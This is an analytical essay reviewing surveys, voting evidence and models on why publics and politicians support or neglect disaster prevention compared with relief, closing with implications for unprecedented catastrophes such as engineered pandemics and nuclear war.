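For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using a commercial panel and weighting the answers to resemble the population. They explained that governments can spend money to prevent disasters or to respond to them later, and reminded people that spending much more might require higher taxes.

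In 2021, 69% of respondents said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20% said the opposite. When they rated each kind of spending separately, 29% wanted "much more" for prevention and 22% wanted "much more" for relief. When asked to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, before the researchers had brought up prevention, 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief.

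The first survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have made prevention unusually popular. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by about 7 percentage points, but a clear majority still prioritized it over relief. In the later survey, some people answered questions only about natural disasters and others only about public health disasters, and both groups supported prevention spending about equally.

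### Support among people with little trust

In 2021, more than half of those who answered a question about trust said they could trust the federal government only some of the time or never. Among people of the same age group, race and gender, those with moderate trust were about 11 percentage points more likely than this low-trust group to put prevention first, and those with high trust were about 10 points more likely.

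Views on experts made a larger difference. People who thought ordinary people need a lot of help from experts to understand science and health were about 18 points more likely to put prevention first than people who thought the public needs little or none. This question doesn't quite measure trust, since someone may trust scientists but feel able to understand a flood warning without them.

Even so, a strong majority in both sceptical groups put prevention before relief, though only around half supported spending more on prevention.

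The direction of these differences fits Jeleva and Rossignol's model, in which distrust lowers demand for mitigation. But the comparisons did not adjust for party, which could account for some of the apparent effect of trust. In 2021, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to trust the federal government and 16 points less likely to put prevention first.

### Arguments, candidates and ballots

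To test whether support for prevention would survive a challenge, Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate how good they found nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasons for prevention averaged 0.64, compared with 0.47 for relief. One of the most persuasive reasons was that experts think each dollar spent on prevention saves $15, the estimate from Healy and Malhotra's research.

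Two of the reasons resembled official estimates, although neither contained a number. The claim that many experts think severe disasters are very likely to happen again soon scored 0.66 as a reason for prevention, while the claim that some experts think they are not very likely scored only 0.28 as a reason for relief. People may have found the warning more believable, or they may have thought a low risk was a poor reason to favour relief.

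Another reason for favoring relief over prevention was that officials can misspend prevention money more easily because its results are harder to see. This reason scored 0.52, halfway between "fair" and "good", and ranked fourth out of ten. Gilens and colleagues conclude that people are not particularly worried about corruption. That conclusion seems a little too strong, and the average does not show how the most distrustful people rated this reason.

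Half the participants said whether they agreed with putting prevention first after reading only the reasons for it, and half after reading both sets of reasons. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, average agreement was 0.80 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. For putting relief first, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55. People clearly preferred prevention, but average agreement was above neutral for both opposing priorities, so some people may have agreed with whatever they had just read about.

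Participants then said how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. A governor who had spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it, while one who had not spent more had avoided both. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 ("definitely would not vote" for the governor) to 1 ("definitely would").

| What the governor did | Average support |
|---|---|
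| Increased prevention spending | 0.57 |
| Did not increase prevention spending | 0.44 |
| Increased relief spending | 0.48 |
| Did not increase relief spending | 0.45 |

The researchers estimate that a governor gains 3.3 times as much from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections. But everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done and none had just received a relief cheque, whereas many real voters have probably never heard of a particular flood-control grant.

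Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes, finding 12 state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, nine of which passed. State legislatures had put 11 of the 12 on the ballot, and voters approved 82% of those, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot from 1990 to 2016. The difference means little, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, but the results give no sign that voters are especially hostile to prevention.

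Most of the successful measures allowed the state to borrow money or use its reserves. The only measure that would have raised a tax failed in California in 2022, although only people with incomes above $2 million would have paid it. It would also have funded zero-emission vehicles, so its defeat is weak evidence of how voters view wildfire prevention.

The largest success was a $4 billion bond for levees and flood control, which 64% of California voters approved in 2006. Gilens and colleagues see the vote as evidence of demand for prevention, and a poll two weeks earlier had predicted the result fairly well. Healy and Malhotra see it as evidence that people want prevention only after a disaster reminds them of the danger. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that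 August. Supporters of the bond mentioned Katrina in the voter guide. Both readings may be correct, because people can favour protection for years but demand it only when a disaster makes it urgent.

### What the survey questions leave out

The survey's main questions did not name a particular disaster, its probability or the price of preventing it. Later questions covered pandemics but still gave no probability or price. Like the polls on AI regulation, the survey therefore shows what people favour but not how much they would pay for it. It also gave respondents no official risk estimates, so it could not test distrust of such estimates.

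The choice between prevention and relief is also a poor test of distrust, because both require the government to spend money. Suppose a voter thinks that a dollar of prevention does $6 worth of good and a dollar of relief does $2 worth. If she concludes that officials waste 90% of what they spend, the values fall to 60 cents and 20 cents. She will still prefer prevention, but she will no longer think either is worth the money.

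An earlier survey that Gilens and colleagues cite came closer to measuring what people would pay. More than 60% of respondents supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood. But whether the dam is worth $14 million depends on how likely the flood is. If there is a 10% chance of a flood during the dam's lifetime, the expected saving is $2 million.

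In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it is needed to avoid terrible losses. These conditions are sensible, but distrustful voters may still think the spending is wasteful or reject officials' explanation of why it is needed.

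### Politicians who misjudge voters

If most people want prevention, politicians may be spending too little on it because they don't realise this. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. They told members of the public how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the damage from past disasters. On average, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each. Legislators, however, thought their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, and they gave more weight to constituents' support for relief.

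The sixfold increase is probably an imprecise measure of demand. A few very high answers could have raised the average, and people might have chosen a smaller increase if they had seen their own tax bill. The comparison between preparedness and relief is more reliable because both questions had the same weaknesses.

Jeleva and Rossignol's voting model assumes that parties know what voters want. If legislators underestimate support for prevention, spending can be low even when voters trust expert estimates. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, suggests that legislators who respond to this demand could improve their chances of re-election, but they would benefit only if voters noticed.

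Successful prevention is hard to notice. When a levee holds, the storm seems ordinary to residents because they can't see the damage the levee prevented. A poll might change the mind of a legislator who has misjudged public opinion, but one who expects no credit for prevention may still prefer to spend the money on something visible.

Publicity might help build support for disaster preparedness. Gilens and colleagues mention an experiment in which local officials were more willing to support repairs requiring a substantial tax increase if they learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. In the late 1990s, the US disaster agency FEMA tried to make preparedness more visible through Project Impact, a programme that gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did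 1.9 percentage points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, publicity could backfire by drawing suspicious voters' attention to the spending. Working through local leaders may reduce that risk. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* found that 65% of American voters were confident in their local community's ability to respond to a disaster, while only 34% were confident in the federal government's preparedness.

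### When leaders do prepare

Some governments prepare much better than others that face similar dangers. *Shocks and Politics* (Bussell, 2025) compared ten African countries, three South Asian countries, and states within India. Mozambique, for example, did more to prepare for natural hazards than neighbouring Zimbabwe, and India did more than Pakistan.

Bussell argues that leaders prepare for disasters when three conditions hold: past disasters have affected many people, the opposition is strong enough to threaten the leaders' hold on power, and the state can carry out its plans. The threat need not come from voters, since an authoritarian government may fear unrest after the next disaster.

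Past disasters matter in this account partly because they help people recognise successful prevention. Without the memory of a deadly cyclone for comparison, people cannot tell whether a later one did less harm because the government prepared well or because the storm was weak. Experience may also make warnings more persuasive. Before a severe cyclone hit the Indian state of Odisha in 2013, people in areas struck by a similar storm in 1999 left days in advance. People elsewhere were more reluctant, and officials had to force some of them to leave.

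The Odisha example comes from officials involved in the evacuation rather than a survey, and it covers whether people left home but not how they voted. Disasters also do not always lead to more preparation. Healy and Malhotra found no clear increase in federal preparedness spending in American counties after greater damage. Bussell's argument may apply mainly to disasters severe enough for people to remember and blame on the government.

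### More concern but less money

A disaster can also make prevention harder to afford. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, built a model in which a climate disaster has two opposite effects. People treat the disaster as stronger evidence of future danger than it is, which raises demand for climate policy. But the disaster also destroys wealth and forces the government to pay for rebuilding. If the second effect is larger, the public becomes more worried while the government does less to limit climate change.

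The same thing can happen to a citizen whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth. If a flood reduces her wealth from 100 to 70, giving up a little money hurts her about 43% more than before. She will then want less prevention unless her estimate of the risk also rises by about 43%, for example from 10% to just over 14%. If it rises only to 12%, she will be more worried about floods but willing to pay less to prevent them.

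Galanis and colleagues illustrate their model with eight major storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other western European countries did. Yet public concern about global warming had tended to rise more where the storms did more economic damage.

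The paper presents this as an illustration, not a test, because 16 countries are too few to firmly establish cause and effect. The number of laws is also a rough measure of effort. Finland's 1990 carbon tax, the world's first, may have mattered more than several minor laws elsewhere. And it is not obvious that one bad year of storms would strain rich countries' budgets for a decade.

There is better evidence that concern often fails to become policy, whatever the reason. Galanis and colleagues cite research on 85 countries which found that more frequent or severe hazards were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Local governments that act after extreme weather usually try to protect residents from the next event rather than limit climate change. Such protection still counts as disaster prevention, even if it is disappointing as climate policy.

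### From familiar disasters to unprecedented ones

Most of this evidence concerns floods, storms and other disasters that people have seen. Voters must rely much more on experts to judge the danger of an engineered pandemic or a war that kills billions, so distrust of experts could reduce support for preventing these catastrophes by more than the 18 points in Gilens and colleagues' survey.

Relief is also much less of an alternative to prevention in the worst catastrophes. Nobody can send relief after human extinction, and after a nuclear war there might be no government able to send it. The money for prevention could instead go to healthcare, schools or lower taxes, and Coleman and colleagues found that Americans ranked extinction well below healthcare and education.

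If Bussell is right about the role of experience, leaders have little political reason to prepare for a catastrophe that has never happened. COVID-19 gave people experience of a pandemic, and in 2021 even most people with low trust in government said the government should have spent more to prepare for it. But that experience may not help people judge preparations for a much deadlier virus. Preparations for nuclear war are even harder to judge, because there is no series of nuclear wars to compare.

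Voters accept large spending on at least one uncertain danger, national defence. Gilens and colleagues compare it with disaster prevention because both protect whole communities and are hard for citizens to monitor. In a 2006 poll, 78% of Americans called defence a very important national priority, and 70% said the same of disaster preparedness. Yet the US government spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence, far more than on disaster preparedness. Public opinion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Defence spending also supports companies, military bases and jobs, and their supporters will fight to keep it. The people whom a future vaccine would save are less likely to campaign for it, because they do not know who they are.
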